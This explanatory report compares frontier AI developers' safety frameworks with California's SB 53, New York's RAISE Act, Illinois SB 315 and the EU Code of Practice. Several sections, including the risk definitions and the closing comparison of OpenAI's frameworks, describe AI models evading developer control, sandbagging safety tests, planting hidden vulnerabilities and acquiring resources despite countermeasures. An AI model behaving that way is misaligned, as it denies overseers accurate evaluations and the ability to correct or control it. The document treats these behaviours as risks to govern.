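# How AI developers coordinate safety frameworks, internal policies and external obligations

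## What does an AI developer have to keep consistent?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each work under several sets of safety rules. The companies wrote some of these rules themselves to address dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Other rules come from legislatures in the United States and the European Union, standards bodies, international summits, customers and cloud providers. The rules often overlap but differ in wording and deadlines, and different teams manage them. Coordination means keeping these promises and duties compatible and making sure someone carries out each one.

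In October 2024, more than a year before California's law on frontier models took effect, Anthropic published plans for its future security measures. The plans included periodic reviews of its security programme against a combination of industry practice, contracts, internal policies, regulations and statutes.

### Six kinds of rule

A safety framework is a developer's own document stating which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The officer is also responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSP is voluntary, and no regulator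 enforces it. The company relies on internal reports of non-compliance and a yearly outside review of its procedures. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework (PF). Under the PF, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders, reviews test results and safeguards and advises management on deployment.

Developers also write down how a model should behave and what people may do with it. Anthropic publishes a constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from its model Claude, and a Usage Policy, which forbids uses such as violent extremism and deceptive election activity. The constitution guides training, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. Anthropic enforces the Usage Policy against its users by restricting or closing accounts. A safeguards or platform team usually does this work. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety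 Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes platform safety teams that define usage policies and act on violations, and a separate preparedness team that measures catastrophic risks. A user who tries to build a cyberweapon therefore concerns both teams.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53, or TFAIA) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Providers can use the EU Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signing is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show equivalent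 compliance in some other way, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). Lawyers usually run this work. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for general counsel (a company's chief lawyers), gives them the job of coordinating the other teams.

Governments and industry groups draft voluntary public pledges, and companies sign them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies began signing eight commitments, including one to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. No court can enforce such a pledge, and reputational pressure seems weak, since Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty signatories had not published the safety framework they promised. Public-policy staff typically keep track of pledges. On its Transparency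 Hub, Anthropic labels each of its practices with the pledges it serves, and reports "considerable overlap" among the pledges. For example, its entry on public reporting is labeled with three pledges.

Security and management standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 27001 covers information security management, and ISO 42001 covers AI management. An outside auditor decides whether a company earns a certificate, and the company's security and compliance teams handle the audit. The auditor cannot impose fines, but a company without a certificate may lose customers who ask for one. Anthropic holds an ISO 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 27001 certification and describes the company's approach to frontier risk as "informed by" ISO 42001, which is a weaker claim than certification.

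Contract terms are the most scattered rules because a developer signs so many contracts. Anthropic promises customers that it will treat their content as confidential, and it requires suppliers that hold its data to undergo independent security audits. It sells Claude both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Contracts with outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need to cover access and confidentiality. Developers also sign agreements with governments. In August 2024, OpenAI announced one with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, on safety research and evaluation. Either party to a commercial contract can usually sue over a breach. Lawyers work with sales or purchasing staff to negotiate the terms, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer must also review major contracts for consistency with the RSP.

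### From voluntary frameworks to law

Anthropic published the first version of the RSP on 19 September 2023, after developing it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In the policy, the company promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. OpenAI published its PF that December. Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and with helping to inform later laws. This is the company's own assessment, though Zhang and colleagues also find that the voluntary frameworks informed the rules of the EU, California and New York.

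Even one such document was hard to follow at first. After the first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 turned publishing a safety framework from a practice of individual companies into an international expectation, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Binding rules followed within about a year and a half. The EU Code appeared in July 2025, and Anthropic announced that it intended to sign. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, effective 1 January 2027. Illinois was the third state to act, in July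 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a few of the Illinois duties start in January 2027. Most start in January 2028, including the first annual independent audits that any US state has required.

SB 53 left much of the substance to the developers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to SB 53 with an additional document. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP stays voluntary. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework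 (FGF) for SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept the PF alongside it.

In February 2026 Anthropic also rewrote the RSP, its voluntary framework, and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared that without fixed thresholds, risk would rise gradually and unnoticed. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. A developer that had made its policies consistent in 2025 therefore had to do so again in 2026, because both the laws and its own documents had changed.

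Developers may face more obligations in California. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that they include security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. These proposals are not yet law.

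### One release, several rules

A hypothetical company with yearly revenue of more than $500 million trains a new model in California. It plans to sell the model across Europe, and one of its first customers is a bank.

A developer's duties begin before it has a model to sell. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started such a training run. The company's own safety framework also applies, but may take effect at a different time or for a different reason. For example, OpenAI notes that its PF does not depend on legal computing thresholds as the FGF does. Staff may use the model internally while it is still being tested, and SB 53 requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of that use.

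When a company launches a model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards before any of the new laws required such reporting. California now requires a transparency report before or at deployment. At launch, the company's usage policy also starts to apply to every customer, and the pledges it signed at Seoul and elsewhere cover the release.

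Selling in Europe adds a second legal entity. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Our imaginary company might divide the work in the same way. Its Irish directors would then oversee the risks of a model that engineers in California had built and tested, which they could do only if they received the test results in a form that fits the European rules.

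The bank will probably ask for security certificates, confidentiality and prompt notice of incidents in its contract. National Law Review predicts that the Illinois law will reshape vendor contracts and purchasing checks even though its duties fall on developers, because business customers will want to see the new disclosures and audits. If the bank buys access through a cloud provider, that provider's terms also apply. If the bank uses the model to decide who gets a loan, it may also be subject to separate laws on automated decisions, which regulate how a system is used rather than the computing power behind it.

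If the company is still selling the model in January 2027, it will also have to meet New York's duties, even though the model has not changed.

### Duplication, gap and contradiction

Rules that apply to the same model can fail to fit together in three ways.

Duplication occurs when two rules require the same work or information and the company produces it twice. The imaginary model's biological-weapons tests belong in its system card, in the Californian transparency report and in the model report that the EU Code requires. Three teams could each write their own account of the same tests. This would waste effort, but the bigger problem is that somebody may correct one account and forget the others. OpenAI reduces the risk by treating the Californian and European reports as a single document.

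A gap is a risk, product or activity that no rule covers or no team looks after. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's RSP concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and the automation of research. They do not include cyberattacks, which the FCF covers. An employee who knew only the RSP might conclude that the company had no formal duty to assess cyberattack risks. Gaps can also occur between sales channels. Anthropic scans for known child-abuse images on the services it runs, but its third-party partners maintain their own detection systems, so someone has to know whether both meet the same standard.

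Two rules contradict each other when the company cannot follow one without breaking the other. Suppose the bank's contract forbids the developer to reveal anything about the bank's use of the model, and a critical safety incident then happens at the bank. SB 53 requires the developer to report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A carefully drafted contract allows disclosures required by law. Without that exception, the developer must breach either the contract or the statute. Milder conflicts are more common. For example, records of how people use a company's models help investigators find misuse, but customers and evaluators often want the company to keep none. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had completed an internal study of how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards.

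Differences in terminology can lead a developer to make contradictory statements even where its duties agree. SB 53 regulates "catastrophic risk" and EU law regulates "systemic risk", and the two definitions differ. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence, and leaves the statutory definition to its compliance documents. OpenAI uses "systemic" in the FGF for both legal terms. A public claim that a model poses no catastrophic risk could therefore be accurate under a company's own policy but wrong under the statute.

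To find such faults, a developer can start from its controls. A control is a specific measure, such as a test, approval or access limit, that carries out a requirement. For example, a control might require several people to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. The developer can then use a crosswalk, a table that links each requirement in one set of rules to its counterparts in others and to the controls that satisfy them. The approval rule could appear there once, beside the requirements of California, the EU Code and ISO 27001. Any requirement with no control beside it is a gap.

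Each risk also needs a risk owner, the named person or body answerable for keeping it within the accepted level. Assurance means that people who did not do the work check that controls exist and function. Its scope can be narrow. For example, the outside review that Anthropic commissions each year covers whether the company followed the RSP's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

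## Where do the laws and the company frameworks overlap, and where do they differ?

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models in nearly identical terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, groups the three laws under a single regulatory template. That template came from California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York amended its act to adopt California's revenue test and cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois copied most of California's definitions into SB 315 and added duties of its own.

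The laws' template for safety frameworks grew out of company practice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The bill makes frameworks compulsory for large developers and lists ten topics each framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the same ten topics.

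The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has many of the same requirements. A company that signs must also write a framework with risk levels, safeguards for each level and a process for updates. But the Code requires some things that no state does. For example, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

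The table compares the main terms. The European column combines the Code with the AI Act because the Act contains the computing threshold, the definition of systemic risk and the fines.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | July 2025 (publication) |
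| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Developers covered** | Anyone who trains such a model; most duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers that sign, whatever their revenue; simpler compliance possible for small firms |
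| **Severe risk** | "Catastrophic risk": a foreseeable, material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same | "Systemic risk": a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, and able to spread at scale |
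| **Risks named** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Same | Same | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; others the provider identifies |
| **Does purely internal use count?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part: the framework must take account of models in development or use |
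| **Framework** | Published in full, with limited redactions | Same | Same | Unredacted to the AI Office; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney General; the state emergency agency for registration | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

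### Who the rules reach

All three states count the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other major changes, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it months later. The European threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but under none of the state laws. The European threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does.

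The revenue test uses the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group counts as a large developer. Developers below $500 million must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break SB 53, but California's Attorney General could not fine it under that law.

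Internal use matters because a developer may rely on a powerful model for months before selling it. California, New York and Illinois explicitly cover this period by requiring large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems supervising it. They expect summaries of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state agency to agree to it. Under the Code, signatories assess risk throughout a model's life, including with lighter tests during development. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the European market, so a model that stays inside the company may never reach that deadline.

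New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement names contacts for the regulator and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the details change. Failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day. SB 53 has no registration requirement, so a Californian developer that has complied with it since January 2026 still has new paperwork to file in 2027.

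### A harm threshold against a broader idea of risk

Under the state definition, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm passes one of the numerical limits, the harm arises from a single incident, and the model contributes to it materially. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

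These conditions exclude some large harms. If a model helped fraudsters steal $2 billion from a million people in separate scams, the losses would not count, because no single incident would come close to $1 billion. If bad news about a model cut a company's market value by $50 billion, that would not count either, because all three laws exclude losses in the value of equity. The laws also exclude the risk from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, which matters for biology, where much dangerous knowledge is in textbooks and journals.

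The largest practical difference is in how they treat cyberattacks. Under the state laws, an attack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If criminals use a model to write malicious software and direct every step of an attack on a hospital network, the risk probably falls outside the definition, however much damage they do. The statutes do not define meaningful oversight, so an attack in which a hacker picks a target, starts an AI agent and checks the results the next morning could fall inside or outside the definition. The Code lists cyber offence as a risk without any such condition, so a signatory must assess how much its model would help human attackers as well as what the model might do alone.

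The European definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a guide to the Code, gives examples that include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. To identify systemic risks, a signatory must first list the risks that could stem from its model, drawing on incidents, monitoring and information from the AI Office. It then studies their nature and sources, decides which are systemic and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. It must include the four named categories, even if its own analysis would have left one out.

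The state definition is easier to apply, and a lawyer can often tell quickly that a harm falls outside it. But it can also lead a company to exclude a serious harm from its safety work because the harm would injure forty people rather than fifty-one. The European definition has no such cutoff, which leaves developers less certain about where their duty stops. Under the Code's precautionary principle, a signatory cannot dismiss a risk just because the scientific data are too weak for a complete assessment, whereas the state laws cover only risks that are "foreseeable and material".

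Even within SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk differs between parts. The part on safety frameworks covers risks from frontier models, meaning those above the computing threshold, while the part that protects whistleblowers covers risks from foundation models, a wider class with no computing threshold. A compliance team that used one definition in all its documents would therefore make a mistake. For example, a safety researcher at a frontier developer could have legal protection for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published framework need not mention that model.

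### Manipulation and other mismatched risks

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers following the Code must always assess the potential for harmful manipulation. For example, a model might persuade large numbers of voters with tailored falsehoods. The state laws do not name this risk, and their definition would usually exclude a manipulation campaign because it might not kill anyone or destroy property.

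Company frameworks differ in how they treat manipulation. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's RSP do not include it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its PF tracks and left it to other measures, such as rules on political uses of its products. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

One argument for leaving manipulation out of a company's framework is that it is hard to measure in a laboratory. Researchers can test whether a model gives correct instructions for making a toxin, but the effect of persuasion depends on the audience, the channel and how many people see the message. Usage rules and account bans may also work better against a propagandist than a capability threshold would. The argument for including manipulation is that an assessment before release could lead the developer to change the model, whereas account bans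 come only after the model is on sale. The Code requires signatories to assess manipulation even if their own frameworks omit it, so those companies need to cover the assessment in another document and assign a team to carry it out.

Anthropic's RSP also covers a risk that none of the four legal texts treats as a category of its own. It has a threshold for models that can automate AI research, because such models could speed up progress faster than safeguards improve. A developer that reduced its policy to the legal minimum would drop that threshold, and no state could penalize it if its published legal framework had never promised one.

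### Following one's own rules or meeting an outside standard

Under the three state laws, the developer largely sets the standard and the state enforces it. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and it can be penalized for failing to follow it. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them.

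A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks could reward modest promises and vague wording. If one developer promises new tests for biological weapons risks every three months and another promises them every year, the first breaks the law by waiting four months, while the second can legally wait a full year. Vague wording also protects a company, since a regulator will struggle to prove that it broke a promise to take "appropriate" steps.

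The laws limit this problem without removing it. A framework that skipped one of the ten required topics would not comply, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for that alone. New York's law requires slightly more than California's, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. Publication also lets researchers, journalists and customers compare companies' promises, so a developer with conspicuously weak thresholds would have to defend them in public, though not in court.

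The Code holds a company's framework to an external standard. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable", and they must update it as methods improve. If other developers found a much better way to test for loss of control, a signatory could fall below the standard without changing anything. A signatory may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again.

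Signatories to the Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as developers do in their company frameworks, so the contrast is smaller than it first looks. The Code requires signatories to justify their criteria, and the AI Office can question the justification, but no official table sets how much risk is too much. Developers therefore keep a good deal of freedom in Europe too, although they cannot defend a weak rule by showing that they followed it.

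The EU and California approaches can also reinforce each other. If a developer writes a demanding framework for the EU's AI Office and publishes the same document as its framework under SB 53, California can penalize the developer for breaking the commitments it made to the AI Office.

### Enforcement and penalties

In California, New York and Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for the main civil penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out lawsuits by private citizens under their acts. Other agencies receive the reports: California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

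*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does give the state some information by requiring developers to report incidents and summarize their assessments of internal use, but these reports come from the companies under scrutiny. Akerman similarly finds that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its framework. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits to check this.

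Europe's maximum fine for a large developer can be hundreds of times larger than California's maximum for a single violation. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be about $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, but a company of that size would probably worry more about the publicity and the investigation than about the fine.

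The EU can fine companies for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching the Code itself. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that carried out every measure could in principle still face questions from the AI Office.

New York's rules are also the most likely to change without a new statute. The state's new office can issue regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions each year, which the Legislature would have to pass. Developers that treat the three state laws as one will need to watch New York in particular.

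### Who has signed the EU Code

Companies can sign all three chapters of the Code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, or only some of them. In August 2025, the companies that had signed all three included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European Commission (2025) said when it published the list that some signatories might not appear on it immediately, and companies may have joined since.

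Meta has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must devise its own evidence to persuade the AI Office that it complies, while signatories can point to measures the Commission already knows. xAI signed only the code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers severe risks, so on those risks it has made the same commitment as Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

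The accord adds the most for Meta, which has not accepted the EU Code's commitments, and for the period before 2028, because no state requires an outside audit until then. It also includes Nvidia, which is best known for supplying the chips that others use to train their models. The accord does not add a new definition of severe risk to those of the states and the EU.

Congress did not enact the accord, and no one can enforce it in court or fine a company for ignoring it. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase that refers to reputational and political pressure. The promises could still acquire legal force if a developer copied them into the framework it publishes under SB 53, because it would then have to keep them or risk a penalty. A developer could also break the Californian law by making a materially misleading public statement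 about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and called for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to National Law Review.

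An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by passing a statute (known as pre-emption), and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026 despite the order, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That summer, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) still gave the New York law's starting date as 1 January 2027. Developers therefore have little reason to delay preparing, since they would breach the state laws if they waited for a federal law that did not come.

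California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The California, New York and Illinois laws would all let a developer follow a suitable federal rule instead of the state's own. In California and New York, the federal rule could replace only the requirements for reporting critical safety incidents. In Illinois, it could replace the entire act if it is at least roughly as strict and requires independent audits.

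No state law gives the same credit for following the EU Code. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed counting a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's safety requirements as compliance with some of the bill's duties, but SB 315 has no such provision. A developer can reuse its European work in Illinois, but it must still show that the work meets each Illinois requirement.

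What a federal law requires matters as much as whether it overrides state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework. If Congress adopted the Californian model and overrode the other states' laws, developers would no longer be subject to the Illinois audits or to New York's power to add reporting duties. Their European duties, including assessing harmful manipulation, would stay the same.

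## Should a developer keep one safety framework or several?

A large developer that already had a voluntary safety policy could meet SB 53's duty to publish a framework by making that policy its legal filing, or by keeping the policy and writing a separate compliance document. With a single document, the developer risks penalties for breaking any of its commitments. Keeping two lets it choose which commitments a regulator can enforce.

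### Who uses which design

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) may serve some regulatory requirements, but the company did not design it to cover them all because it wants the RSP to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. It handles other legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic describes the RSP as its view of what best practices should be, even where they differ from the law. In February 2026, it named its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) among the public documents through which it addresses California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code.

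OpenAI's two documents are more closely connected. OpenAI calls the PF "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and says that the FGF applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. In California, the FGF is the framework that SB 53 requires, but in Europe it is only the public summary of a fuller, unpublished Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI therefore has at least three documents about largely the same risks.

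Other large developers' practices are less clear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists published policies from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, among others, but a published policy is not necessarily a legal filing. According to Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, a commentary written the week the FGF appeared, Google DeepMind had published no separate compliance document. If that is right, its Frontier Safety Framework probably serves as both safety policy and compliance document. The company's addition of harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU Code, is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Whether Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each use one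 document for both purposes remains unconfirmed.

A developer could write a single framework for both California and Europe. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, and its August version drew mainly on the EU Code. METR revised it after California enacted SB 53, and the November version has new sections on internal-use risk reports and a changelog. It also has a key that marks whether a passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither. In a real framework, such a key would let readers see which promises the law required and which the company had added.

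However, METR does not believe that its template is state-of-the-art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, and would not recommend it if there were no legal requirements to meet. A developer that adopted a document like this as its only policy could satisfy two regulators and still have a weaker policy than its own safety staff would want.

### OpenAI's two documents, level by level

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three Tracked Categories, which the company measures for each deployment the framework covers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two levels. A model reaches High when it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical when it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI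 must have safeguards even while developing it. The framework also lists five Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting levels. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, so the levels may change.

The FGF has four risk areas and, for three of them, a table of three tiers.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Match |
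|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tier 2 | Almost identical wording |
| | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Tier 3 | Almost identical wording |
| **Nuclear and radiological weapons** | Research Category with no levels | Within the CBRN area, but Tiers 2 and 3 focus on biological and chemical threats | No matching level |
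| **Cyberattacks** | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Tier 2: the same, with "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | Close, with an added condition |
| | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Tier 3 | Almost identical wording |
| **AI self-improvement** | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | A cause of loss of control, with no tiers of its own | No matching level |
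| **Deception and autonomy** | Four Research Categories with no levels | Loss of control, Tiers 1 to 3, mostly exploratory | Similar topics, no matching levels |
| **Harmful manipulation** | No category | A risk area with no tier table | FGF only |
| **Capabilities below High** | No level | Tier 1 for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control | FGF only |

The biological and chemical levels match so closely that one set of tests can serve both documents. PF High and FGF Tier 2 both compare the model's help for a novice with the tools available in 2021. The top cyber levels also match. The lower cyber levels could diverge because the FGF refers to small organizations. For example, a model might automate attacks on well-defended targets but need so much computing power that only a large state agency could afford to use it. Such a model would probably reach High under the PF, but OpenAI could argue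 that it had not reached Tier 2.

The largest mismatch is in AI self-improvement. Suppose a new model does the work of a good mid-career research engineer and cannot hide anything from its monitors. It would reach High under the PF, and High requires stronger security controls. In the FGF's table for loss of control, Tier 1 describes a model whose abilities do not approach those of expert humans, while Tier 2 describes a model that matches an expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. A model that is highly capable but cannot evade detection fits neither description well. OpenAI says the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory except for self-improvement, but the table doesn't contain the PF's self-improvement thresholds.

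The FGF's remaining loss-of-control material resembles the PF's Research Categories. One of these is sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. The FGF lists mild sandbagging as a Tier 1 example. Its Tier 2 examples include hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review, and its Tier 3 examples include acquiring resources despite active countermeasures. The FGF goes further than the PF here by sorting these behaviours into tiers, even if the tiers are provisional.

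Manipulation gets the weakest treatment in the FGF. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm in the other three areas, but is still developing an approach for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. METR's template advises developers to include every selected risk and to set at least one tier beyond their models' current capabilities. The FGF sets no such tier for manipulation, although the fuller framework it summarizes for Europe might.

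The two documents also define severe harm differently. The PF defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The FGF closely follows SB 53's much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as severe harm under the FGF but not under the PF.

The FGF's definition sets a lower limit than the PF's, but this has had little visible effect on where OpenAI sets its capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The FGF's upper two tiers largely repeat the PF's levels, possibly because those levels already catch models capable of lesser harms. OpenAI notes in the PF that its safeguards address many risks below that document's limit.

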